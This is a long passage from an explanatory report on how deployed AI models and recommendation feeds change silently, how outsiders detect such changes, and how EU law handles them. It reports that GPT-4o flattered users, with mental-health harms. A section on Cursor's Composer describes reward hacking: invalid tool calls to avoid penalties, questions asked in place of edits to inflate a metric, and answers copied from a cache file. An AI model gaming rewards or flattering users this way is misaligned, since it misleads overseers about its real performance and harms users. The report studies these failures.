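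Earlier signs had appeared in March, when Altman and other leaders received a flood of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so the company could not tell how widespread the problem was.

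The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. One of the three who died was Adam Raine, a California teenager who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and died by suicide in April. The cases show that serious trouble could continue for months without the public outcry that met HH within a day. They are not enough to establish how many crises the flattering versions caused, because some of the people might have become ill anyway and there is no comparison with earlier versions. Raine's conversations also began before the April update.

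OpenAI had also worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a study that followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month and drew on a survey of more than 4,000 users. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not prove that heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more, but it was another good reason to be careful with an update that brought people back more often.

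In August, about five months after the emails to Altman, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. An update in October improved how GPT-5 responded to users in distress. Psychiatrists at Stanford University who compared the two models agreed that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems, though it could miss a harmful pattern that developed over a long conversation.

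After the August release, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Among 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people. The estimate cannot show whether the new model reduced the number, because there is no matching figure for the spring.

OpenAI therefore took months to address the slower harms, less time than Facebook needed but far longer than the weekend it took to reject HH. The pressure behind that decision remained. In October 2025, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

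### Cursor's five-hour cycle

OpenAI fed users' reactions into updates it released every few months. Cursor, a code editor with built-in language models, found a way to release such updates several times a day.

It started with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. The user accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average:

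0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training for Cursor's Tab model favours a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new checkpoint (a saved state of the model) and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If that second figure is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) called Tab the first success in improving a production service this way.

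*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar system for Composer, Cursor's model for larger programming tasks. Cursor's editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint. The company turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, which it uses to adjust the model's parameters through reinforcement learning (RL). It then tests the new checkpoint and releases it if performance has not dropped significantly.

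The whole cycle takes about five hours. At that rate, Cursor could release more than 1,700 checkpoints a year under one name. Cursor keeps the cycle short because training works best on data from the model being trained. Using data from an older checkpoint would increase the risk of reinforcing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

ByteDance's Monolith updates parts of its models every minute, but Cursor tests and releases one complete model at a time. Cursor could therefore number and keep every checkpoint. An outside researcher who saw those numbers could at least tell whether two tests had used the same model.

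Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. The new version's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not give error margins or the number of users, or make clear whether the percentages are relative. The measures are also close to the signals Cursor trains on, so gains on them are weaker evidence of a better model than gains on something the training did not reward.

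### When the reward goes wrong

Models trained with reinforcement learning often learn to earn rewards without doing what the designers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking or reward gaming. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer.

Cursor at first discarded any training example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures. Jackson and colleagues do not say how they noticed the problem.

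In the other case, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits. Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. A question is sometimes the right response, but nothing in the reward limited how often Composer asked. The share of responses with an edit began to drop steeply. Cursor was tracking that share, noticed the drop and changed the reward.

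A made-up example shows why tracking it was necessary. Suppose users make 100 requests, 80 easy and 20 risky. Edits last 90% of the time on easy requests and 50% on risky ones.

| Behaviour | Edits made | Edits that last | Share that last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer edits every time | 100 | 72 + 10 = 82 | 82% |
| Composer asks a question on risky requests | 80 | 72 | 90% |

The share of edits that last goes up, although users end up with ten fewer lasting edits. If Cursor had tracked only that share, the fault would have looked like an improvement.

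Jackson and colleagues argue that reward gaming is a bigger risk in live training but harder for a model to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their code to work and will object if it doesn't, so each attempt to cheat "essentially becomes a bug report".

Cursor did repair its reward after both cases, but neither supports the argument very well, because a user's complaint becomes a bug report only if the company records it and someone looks at it. Cursor was discarding the evidence of broken tool calls, so they earned no penalty however much they annoyed users. It found the excess questions through a separate measure of editing.

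The argument also assumes that the reward "truly captures what users want", and reward gaming happens where it does not. GPT-4o's flattery is a harder case, because the users in the A/B test liked it and their approval was the reward. Code offers a better check than conversation, since a program that crashes will annoy its author however the model describes it. But Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, and a security flaw may take months to surface, so until then the flawed code counts as an edit that lasted.

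Simulated training can also reveal more faults than the comparison suggests. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes a model that had to rebuild deleted features of a program. The model recovered one deleted function's signature, the line that defines its inputs, from a leftover cache file instead of working it out. Cursor found this and similar tricks with automated monitoring tools, without any users. Finding a fault in simulation also spares customers from encountering it.

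### Other providers by late 2026

When Cursor's engineers published their account of Tab, OpenAI had already updated GPT-4o five times under one name, and DeepSeek had made ten documented releases under the name deepseek-chat. The engineers therefore oversimplified when they wrote that most other providers trained on fixed datasets or paid labellers and released a named model every few months. Still, OpenAI and DeepSeek changed their models occasionally, not several times a day.

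xAI may have come closer to Cursor's practice. It released Grok 4.20 as a public beta on 17 February 2026 and a second beta on 3 March. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* says that the model improves every week from real-world use and quotes Elon Musk's statement that major upgrades were "still landing every week". Basenor is a retailer's blog, so this is weak evidence of how xAI trained the model. Weekly upgrades could also come from new prompts or tools, or from ordinary training in the laboratory.

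xAI has since used data from Cursor's users to improve Grok too. By June, it was testing Grok 4.5, which it had improved with Cursor's coding data, and Musk was planning frequent new models, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*. When a company trains a new, named model on such data, users can see that the model has changed, unlike when it updates a live one every five hours.

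SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build around the start of December. SpaceX now owns both Grok and the system that retrains Composer, though it does not necessarily use the same method for Grok. The editor also offers OpenAI's GPT-6 models, so a programmer who finds that Grok Build has got worse must first work out which company's model they were using.

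## Detecting unannounced changes in language models

A user who suspects that a language model has got worse can resend last month's prompts and compare the answers. Some answers will differ even if the model hasn't changed, because the software picks each token partly at random. Turning down the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, doesn't remove all the variation. Providers process many users' requests in batches, and both the other requests in a batch and the chip that handles the request can slightly alter the arithmetic.

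A tester needs to know whether a model's answers differ by more than an unchanged model's would. A statistical test starts from the null hypothesis, the assumption that nothing has changed, and rejects it when the observed difference would be improbable if it were true. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put 1,506 opinion questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5, and 27% of the answers changed. They also ran each snapshot twice. The two runs differed on 2.8% of questions for the March snapshot and 7.0% for the June one, so chance explains only a small part of the 27%.

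Requiring a larger difference before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but misses more small changes. Sending more prompts reduces both kinds of error but costs more. In continuous monitoring, the tester can also wait for more evidence, so *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the problem as limiting false alarms while keeping the delay in detecting a change short.

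### How false alarms add up

Suppose a tester checks 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) every hour, and no model ever changes.

| Chance of a false alarm in each test | False alarms a day | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 227 | 82,782 |
| 1% | 45 | 16,556 |
| 0.1% | 4.5 | 1,656 |
| One in a million | 0.005 | 1.7 |

The 5% threshold that many scientists use for a single experiment would cause too many false alarms here. Even with one endpoint, the chance of at least one false alarm on the first day would be 71% if the tests were independent. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) re-ran a 5% test after every new observation, which Li describes as standard industry practice, and the test raised a false alarm on 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

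The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) use it in *You've Changed* when they compare many features of a model's writing at once, such as emotional tone and range of vocabulary. For a year of hourly tests on 189 endpoints, the correction would cut a 5% threshold to about three in 100 million, which is so strict that a single test would miss many real changes.

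Several newer methods instead combine evidence across tests by treating it as a gambler's winnings. Suppose the old model answers "yes" to a question half the time. The tester starts with an imaginary $1 and, before each new answer, bets half the current sum on "no" at even odds. A "no" multiplies the sum by 1.5 and a "yes" multiplies it by 0.5. If the model is unchanged, the sum stays at $1 on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20, however long the test runs. If the model now says "no" 90% of the time, the sum typically reaches $20 after about ten answers.

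With 189 endpoints, the tester could raise the target to 189 × $20 = $3,780. This would keep the chance of any false alarm across all the endpoints to at most 5%, but detecting the same change would take about 28 answers instead of ten. The 5% limit holds only if the tester has accurately measured how the old model answers.

### Reading the probabilities of one token

Some services return an answer together with the probabilities the model used to generate it, usually as logarithms. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) showed that these numbers can be used to test for changes very cheaply.

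The tester sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, together with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens, usually between 5 and 20 of them. The tester repeats the request several times in each of two periods. If a token is missing from one reply's list, it gets the lowest value on that list, since its true value can't be higher. The test then compares the averages:

S = average over all tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

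Here is an invented example with three tokens.

| Token | Mean before | Mean after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | −0.50 | −0.56 | 0.06 |
| "It" | −1.60 | −1.45 | 0.15 |
| "X" | −2.90 | −3.05 | 0.15 |
| Average (S) | | | 0.12 |

To judge whether 0.12 is large, a computer pools the replies from both periods, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, and recalculates S each time. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give an S of 0.12 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

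A one-letter prompt can detect a change because further training usually alters parameters throughout a model, which shifts its predictions even for prompts unrelated to the training. Prompts of up to 33 tokens detected changes only slightly better.

Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 290 altered copies of five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They gave some copies extra training, deleted parameters from others and added random noise to the rest. They compared the method with a quiz of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and with a test that compares the 50-token replies a model gives to 25 prompts. AUC here is the probability that a test gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one.

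| Test | AUC (95% range) | Cost of a year of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.92 (0.86–0.96) | $0.14 |
| Algebra quiz | 0.88 (0.80–0.94) | $332 |
| Comparison of replies | 0.67 (0.61–0.73) | $146 |

The new method's overall lead over the quiz is uncertain because their ranges overlap, but it costs less than a thousandth as much and was clearly better at detecting small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of a thousandth of a model's parameters, whereas the quiz needed a deletion of about a sixteenth and the comparison of replies about half. It could often detect a single step of extra training. All three tests had difficulty detecting LoRA, a cheaper form of training that alters a model far less. The models tested had at most eight billion parameters, so these accuracy figures may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

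### Four months of hourly checks

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers, sending requests every hour over more than four months in 2025. They followed each endpoint for about 12 weeks on average.

The researchers could not know when a model had really changed, so they set a strict rule for alarms in the field study. Each hour they compared the latest 24 samples with the 24 before them. They counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities had typically risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7. The rule therefore required much larger changes than the smallest ones the method had detected in laboratory tests. It could also miss a gradual change, because each day's samples might differ only slightly from the previous day's.

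They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models. A company that hosts such a model can run it on different software or at lower numerical precision, or serve an altered copy, so the model may be less stable than users might expect.

The figure of 34 out of 37 partly reflects which models the researchers monitored. If the endpoints run by OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure all served proprietary models, the other 152 served open-weight ones. Those 152 had about 1.1 suspected changes per endpoint per year, compared with about 0.3 for the proprietary models. The proprietary rate is still lower, but it is based on only three events. OpenAI's own 19 endpoints produced no alarms.

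No provider confirmed any of the changes. Chauvin and colleagues wrote to four of the providers in mid-2025. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly.

The method also works only if providers reveal probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 60 providers, only 23% of the endpoints that responded revealed them. Providers can also make the test more expensive by requiring longer outputs. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models for requests made through OpenRouter, but not for those made through its own API.

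### Services that hide the probabilities

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same lead author, describes a method that needs only the text of the answers. The temperature is set to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely token. Most prompts then produce the same first token every time. But for a few prompts, called border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny variations in the arithmetic determine which one is picked. Even a slight change to the model's parameters usually breaks the tie, and the same token is then picked every time.

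To find border inputs, the tester sends many random one-token prompts three times each and keeps those that give more than one answer. The tester then sends each of these 50 times to record how the model normally responds. For each later check, the tester sends five of the border inputs three times each.

With only three repeats, a test with one border input would often mistake chance for a change, because an unchanged model with two evenly tied tokens will give the same token all three times in a quarter of checks (2 × 0.5³). The chance that all five inputs do this at once is about one in 1,000. Ten repeats of a single input would cut that input's rate from 25% to 0.2%, but each check of it would take more than three times as many requests. Chauvin and colleagues found that spreading the requests over several inputs worked better than repeating one.

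The method reached an AUC of 0.90 on altered copies of nine open-weight models, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best text-only alternative reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

The researchers also tested 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. They could match one directly to a public record. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI began sending requests for Mistral's Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a larger model. Together AI had listed this in its changelog, so the change was not silent. A change-detection test cannot distinguish silent changes from announced ones, so identifying the silent ones also requires checking what the provider disclosed.

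A later search found at least one usable border input for 78% of 131 endpoints. These inputs are specific to a model, so the tester may have to find new ones after each change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids this by sending every model the same fixed prompts. Each check takes 800 short requests. The software turns the replies into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, compares these with the first set it collected, and adds up the evidence from successive checks.

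In trials on a model the researchers controlled, the monitoring software detected a new model version, a switch of software and a cut in numerical precision at the next hourly check. It detected a small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, only after combining evidence from 18 checks, because no single check gave enough.

### What an alarm means

In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' software raised an alarm about a model hosted by the company Parasail. Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. This is rare confirmation that such a test works on a live service, but the alarm did not show whether users got worse answers. One of the 37 alarms in the 2025 field study probably came from a superficial change in how the service converted tokens into text, since the probabilities had not changed.

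These tests can also miss changes that matter. Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider could shorten its model's answers without affecting the first token. Rare faults are also hard to detect. Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model, so a tester sending that model one request an hour would have encountered the error about once every five days.

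Testers can easily misread a change in a model even when they know it has happened. The best-known example is a 2023 study in which Chen and colleagues compared two named snapshots of GPT-4, from March and June that year. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of replies that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%. Critics objected that the researchers had mistaken a change of format for a loss of ability, because the June snapshot put marks around its code that make it display neatly in a chat window but stop it from running.

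Chen and colleagues' own figures support the critics. With the extra text removed, the March snapshot still solved 52% of the problems and the June snapshot solved 70%, so GPT-4 had become better at programming. Chen and colleagues counted the new format as a fault because they had asked for code only. This is also reasonable, since a program that ran GPT-4's replies automatically would have stopped working.

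GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones also fell, from 84% to 51%. The June snapshot had stopped working through the problem step by step, even when asked to, and called almost every number composite. Answering this way scored about 50% because half of the 1,000 numbers were composite, and would have scored about 90% on a test with 90% composite numbers. The result shows that GPT-4 was answering differently, but it is weak evidence about how well it could have done the mathematics.

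Average scores can also hide changes in individual answers. GPT-4's score on a medical exam fell by only about four percentage points, but 12% of its answers changed, because the June snapshot corrected some old errors and made new ones. *ChatLog* (2023), an early project that asked ChatGPT the same questions daily and monthly, reported mostly small shifts on common benchmarks, according to Chen and colleagues, but individual answers may have changed more.

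### Testing for one kind of harm

Someone worried about a particular harm can measure it directly. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) give the old and new models the same prompts and score every answer for one behaviour, such as toxicity. They then use a statistical test based on betting, which raises an alarm if the two sets of scores differ by more than a tolerance that a company or regulator can set.

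The researchers removed the safety training from three open-weight models in stages, saving ten versions of each. Using up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the versions of Meta's Llama 3 closest to the original almost 80% of the time. When the researchers compared the original models with themselves, the test raised false alarms less than 5% of the time.

Training Llama 3 on ordinary tasks also made its answers more toxic. The most toxic version, which had learned to describe computer code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse fewer requests. A company that tested only the skills it meant to improve would have missed the increase in toxicity.

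To set the tolerance, Richter and colleagues measured how much Llama 3's toxicity scores varied when only the sampling settings changed. With the tolerance set to that amount, the test still detected all the retrained versions. With a higher tolerance, it missed the smaller shifts.

The test does not show whether a change is good or bad. In a translation trial, for example, it raised an alarm after about 100 prompts because the second model translated much better than the first. It is also not designed to find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. The test needs a reliable score, which nobody has yet for behaviours such as deception.

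Testers could combine a cheap test with a behavioural one. Chauvin and colleagues suggest running their cheap test often and investigating further when it detects a possible change. Their field study found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, so following up each one with a full evaluation would mean less than one evaluation per endpoint per year on average. Testers would still need to run some evaluations at fixed times to catch changes the cheap test misses.

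The scoring can change too, particularly if another language model does it. Li proposes keeping a fixed set of answers that people have already scored and regularly having the AI judge rescore them. The answers never change, so if the judge's scores for them shift, the judge must have changed. Li tested this by switching the judge from one version of Google's Gemini to another. The method detected the switch in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the model under evaluation. Pinterest checks its labelling models in a similar way.

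### Twelve models during an election

The tests so far record whether a model changed but keep little of what it said. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 prompts to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024 and kept the answers. They wrote 573 questions and asked each one in 22 ways, for example after "I am a Democrat" or with a request for a short answer.

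Some questions were about events before 2024, so news from the campaign should not have affected the answers. Others asked about the candidates' current positions or who would win. Eight of the models had no internet access, and the researchers set their temperature to zero. If these models' answers changed and stayed changed, the campaign could not have been the direct cause.

Cen and colleagues converted each answer into numbers that represent its meaning and measured how far those numbers were from the average for answers to the same question. They found three sudden, lasting shifts.

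| Date in 2024 | Models affected | Known cause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Several Claude and GPT models | None |
| 24 September | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among others | None |
| 2 October | GPT-4o | OpenAI moved the name to a newer snapshot |

The October shift is a useful check on the method because it appeared only in GPT-4o and at the right time. The September shifts are harder to explain. Anthropic and OpenAI are competitors, so it would be a coincidence if both had changed their models on 3 September. A change in the study's own software could have affected both companies' models at once, although Google's Gemini did not shift. The researchers started using a different Perplexity model around that date. They say only that the cause is unclear.

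The changes in wording were small. Before 3 September, when asked to predict how men and women would vote, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically began its answers by describing an accurate prediction as "not possible". After that date, it was more likely to begin with "I apologize". It declined to make a prediction both before and after the change, so the information available to a voter would have been the same.

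The study cost the researchers $33,482, on top of $11,300 in free credits from OpenAI and Google. It produced a public record that others can search for problems nobody thought of in 2024, which they could not do with a log of one-token replies to the letter "x". However, the researchers tested the models through developer APIs rather than the chatbots that most voters use. The chatbots limited the number of questions and adapted to earlier conversations, so a daily survey of this size would have required a steady supply of new accounts.

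### What providers disclose

Outsiders would need fewer of these tests if providers published what they changed. In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall released their Silent Updates Scorecard, which rates nine providers on 29 questions about disclosure. The average was 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI had the most points, 23, and Meta the fewest, 8. Cohere scored 22, but two of the 37 points did not apply to it, so its percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's.

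| What the provider offers | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| A public changelog | 8 |
| Safety results in figures | 7 |
| Changelog entries on how existing models' behaviour has changed | 3 |
| Terms that clearly allow outside benchmarking | 3 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
| A way to confirm that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 |

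Providers publish a lot about safety, but outsiders can't confirm that it applies to the model they are using. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Developers can request a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the report does not say whether OpenAI tested that one. Anthropic came closest by naming the snapshot it had evaluated, but outsiders must still take its word that this is the model they get. The name deepseek-chat covered ten documented releases, so it could not identify which one had been evaluated.

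None of the seven providers with a chatbot disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was running, so someone who tests a model through the API cannot assume the results apply to the chatbot of the same name.

Providers' terms of service can also discourage outsiders from checking for changes. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine providers as restricting benchmarking, but only Cohere bans it explicitly. The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, forbid using their services to develop competing products, and a provider might apply that rule to benchmarking. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in 2025 under such a clause, and benchmarking was reportedly among its concerns. An academic who publishes test results is in a different position from a competitor, so six probably overstates how many providers would object to independent research.

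The scorecard has other limits. One person did all the scoring, though a co-author later checked the evidence. The scorecard covers only what was public during the study, and the researchers had limited access to Meta's service for part of that time, which may have lowered Meta's score. It also measures disclosure rather than stability, so a provider that changes its models every week and documents each change could score higher than one that never changes them and publishes little.

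It is technically possible to provide the missing link between evaluations and served models. The hosting company Replicate labels each version of a model with a code calculated from its contents and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall explain that an evaluator who records the code can later check whether the service is running an identical copy.

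## What the law counts as a change

Replicate provides its codes voluntarily. A law that requires companies to disclose or reassess changes has to define which changes count, and most such laws use words like "significant", "critical" or "substantial". These words suit a product launch better than a system that changes every day.

The main example for feeds is the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022. Its strictest duties cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces those duties.

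### Describing the ranking

Article 27, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires a platform to set out the "main parameters" of its recommender systems in its terms and conditions. These include the criteria "most significant in determining the information suggested" to the user. According to the law firm Freshfields, the platform must also describe the relative importance of parameters such as watch history or location.

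A platform can do this in words, without publishing its ranking weights. If its terms stated that a predicted comment counts for more than a predicted like, the statement would still be true after engineers doubled the comment weight, as in the example of Maria's feed, and after any number of nightly retrainings.

A change like Facebook's Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI) would probably require new wording in the platform's terms, because it made interactions between friends much more important. Platforms must tell users about significant changes to their terms, so Facebook would have had to send a notice. But the notice could have been as vague as the company's 2018 announcement.

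### Assessing the risk

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) also requires the largest services to assess "systemic risks", including harm to minors, elections and mental health. They must do this at least once a year and "prior to deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks.

Overnight retraining adds no functionality, so it would not trigger the extra assessment. MSI is a harder case because it had a large effect on what people saw, but Facebook could have argued that new ranking weights are not a functionality, since users had the same buttons as before. The platform also has to judge before launch whether a critical impact is likely, and Facebook expected MSI to be good for its users.

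The phrase covers changes that reduce a risk as well as those that increase it. Read literally, it could have required Meta to assess some of its 63 emergency changes in 2020 before using them against false claims about the election.

| Duty under the DSA | Daily retraining | A change like MSI |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the main parameters | Not triggered | Probably triggered, without the numbers |
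| Assess risks every year | Covered once a year | Covered within a year |
| Assess risks before certain launches | Not triggered | Arguable |
| Undergo an independent audit every year | Covered once a year | Covered after launch |
| Give researchers data | Only on request | Only on request |

If the DSA had applied in 2018, Facebook would have had to assess MSI's risks by January 2019 at the latest, even if it had skipped the assessment before launch. By then it had the summer surveys and the November memo on negative comments, and the Commission could have asked for both. The public would have waited longer, because platforms did not publish their first DSA assessments, from August 2023, until late November 2024. Platforms may also leave out confidential material. Even so, with a similar delay, the public would have seen a report on MSI in 2020, more than a year before the Wall Street Journal's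 article.

But a yearly report doesn't guarantee a remedy. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission alleged that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The risk had appeared in Meta's first four annual assessments of Facebook and Instagram and had "remained largely unchanged". Meta can still contest the finding.

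### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission can ask for more than the yearly reports. In January 2025 it ordered X to keep internal documents about future changes to its recommender algorithms until the end of that year. X therefore had to preserve the kind of record missing from the 2020 election experiment, though only for the regulator.

A year later, the Commission began testing the rule on pre-launch assessments when it opened an investigation into Grok and extended an existing one into X's recommender systems. It is examining, among other things, whether Grok's functions had such a critical impact on X's risks that X should have assessed them before deployment. The investigation also covers X's switch to a recommender system based on Grok, so a decision could clarify whether replacing the model behind a feed counts as deploying a functionality.

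According to its list of enforcement actions, the European Commission had fined only one social network, X, under the DSA by 6 November 2026. Most of its other cases about feeds had reached only preliminary findings, which a company can answer before the Commission decides.

| Date | Company | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2025 | Meta and TikTok | Researchers' access to public data | Preliminary finding |
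| 5 December 2025 | X | Researchers' access, advertising records and blue check marks | Fine of €120 million |
| 26 January 2026 | X | Grok and recommender systems | Investigation |
| 6 February 2026 | TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary finding |
| 10 July 2026 | Meta | Addictive design | Preliminary finding |
| 6 November 2026 | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the feed | Preliminary finding |

The February finding concerned features such as infinite scrolling, which the Commission said could put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the finding "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). The July finding against Meta also covered personalised recommendation algorithms (MediaPost, *EU Commission*, 2026).

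The November finding deals most directly with ranking. In the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, officials object that the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even if the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. They told reporters that the finding was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender system (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). TikTok's risk assessments had identified some of the problems, but the Commission said the company had not analysed them properly or adopted suitable safeguards.

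The finding came almost 33 months after the Commission opened its case in February 2024. A company that retrained its feed once a day would have updated it nearly 1,000 times in that period. Evidence gathered early in the case may therefore describe a feed that no longer exists. But the Commission objects to a general feature of the design, which is that people see more of a topic after interacting with it. Retraining alone would not remove that feature. A case about a particular ranking weight would go out of date much sooner.

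### Researchers' access to data

Until August 2024, researchers and journalists could use Meta's CrowdTangle tool to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta then closed it and offered a replacement, the Meta Content Library. Researchers at academic and nonprofit institutions must apply for access to the library. The closure cut off any study that relied on CrowdTangle for continuous measurements, and it shut out most newsrooms.

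The Commission had opened a case against Meta that April, partly because of the planned closure. The part of the case about a tool for monitoring elections was still open on 30 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get data. Those who meet basic conditions, including researchers at nonprofits, can request data already public on the platform. Researchers who pass a vetting process can request internal data to study systemic risks.

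Detailed rules on researchers' access to internal data took effect on 29 October 2025 (SCL, *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*). The rules list the results of A/B tests on new features as an example of what researchers may request. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, is already using this route to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

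A change to a feed triggers neither kind of access. Researchers must first suspect a change, then ask for the right data from the right dates. The platform can't hand over what it hasn't kept, such as the old parameters that a system like Monolith overwrites.

Access to public data has also worked badly. The European Commission preliminarily found that neither TikTok nor Meta gave researchers adequate access (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). SCL describes burdensome procedures that could leave researchers with partial or unreliable data.

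The outcome of the finding against Meta is unclear. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, from 30 November 2026, covers how users report illegal posts and appeal against moderation. The Commission closed two other parts of the same proceedings that day because the conditions for continuing were not met, but the Brussels Times report does not identify them.

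### Faults in TikTok's research interface

*Harnessing Big Data, Hindered by Bias* (Bai and Gu, 2026) checked the data that TikTok supplies to approved researchers. Bai and Gu took 6,373 videos posted by 14 popular comedians in Britain and the United States between 2020 and 2022. They compared the results from TikTok's research interface with figures they had collected by hand and with data from a commercial analytics company.

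The interface returned more videos than the other methods and supplied eight kinds of information that the others lacked. But it had transcripts for only about 10% of the videos, and it had more transcripts for American men than for the other creators. Its view counts were systematically lower than those collected by hand, but its comment and share counts were higher. Collecting the figures on different days would not easily explain this, because all three counts normally grow over time.

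Some of these gaps also vary over time, which could mislead someone watching for a change. The data included 792 videos from one British comedian, but the transcripts began only in September 2021. A researcher who searched the transcripts for a topic would see it first appear that month, even if the comedian had been joking about it since 2020.

When Bai and Gu collected their data in April 2024, the interface covered videos, comments and creators' profiles, but did not show which videos the feed had recommended to whom. The best available sign of a ranking change was therefore a shift in views, one of the figures the study found unreliable. TikTok may have fixed some of these faults since.

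### ChatGPT as a search engine

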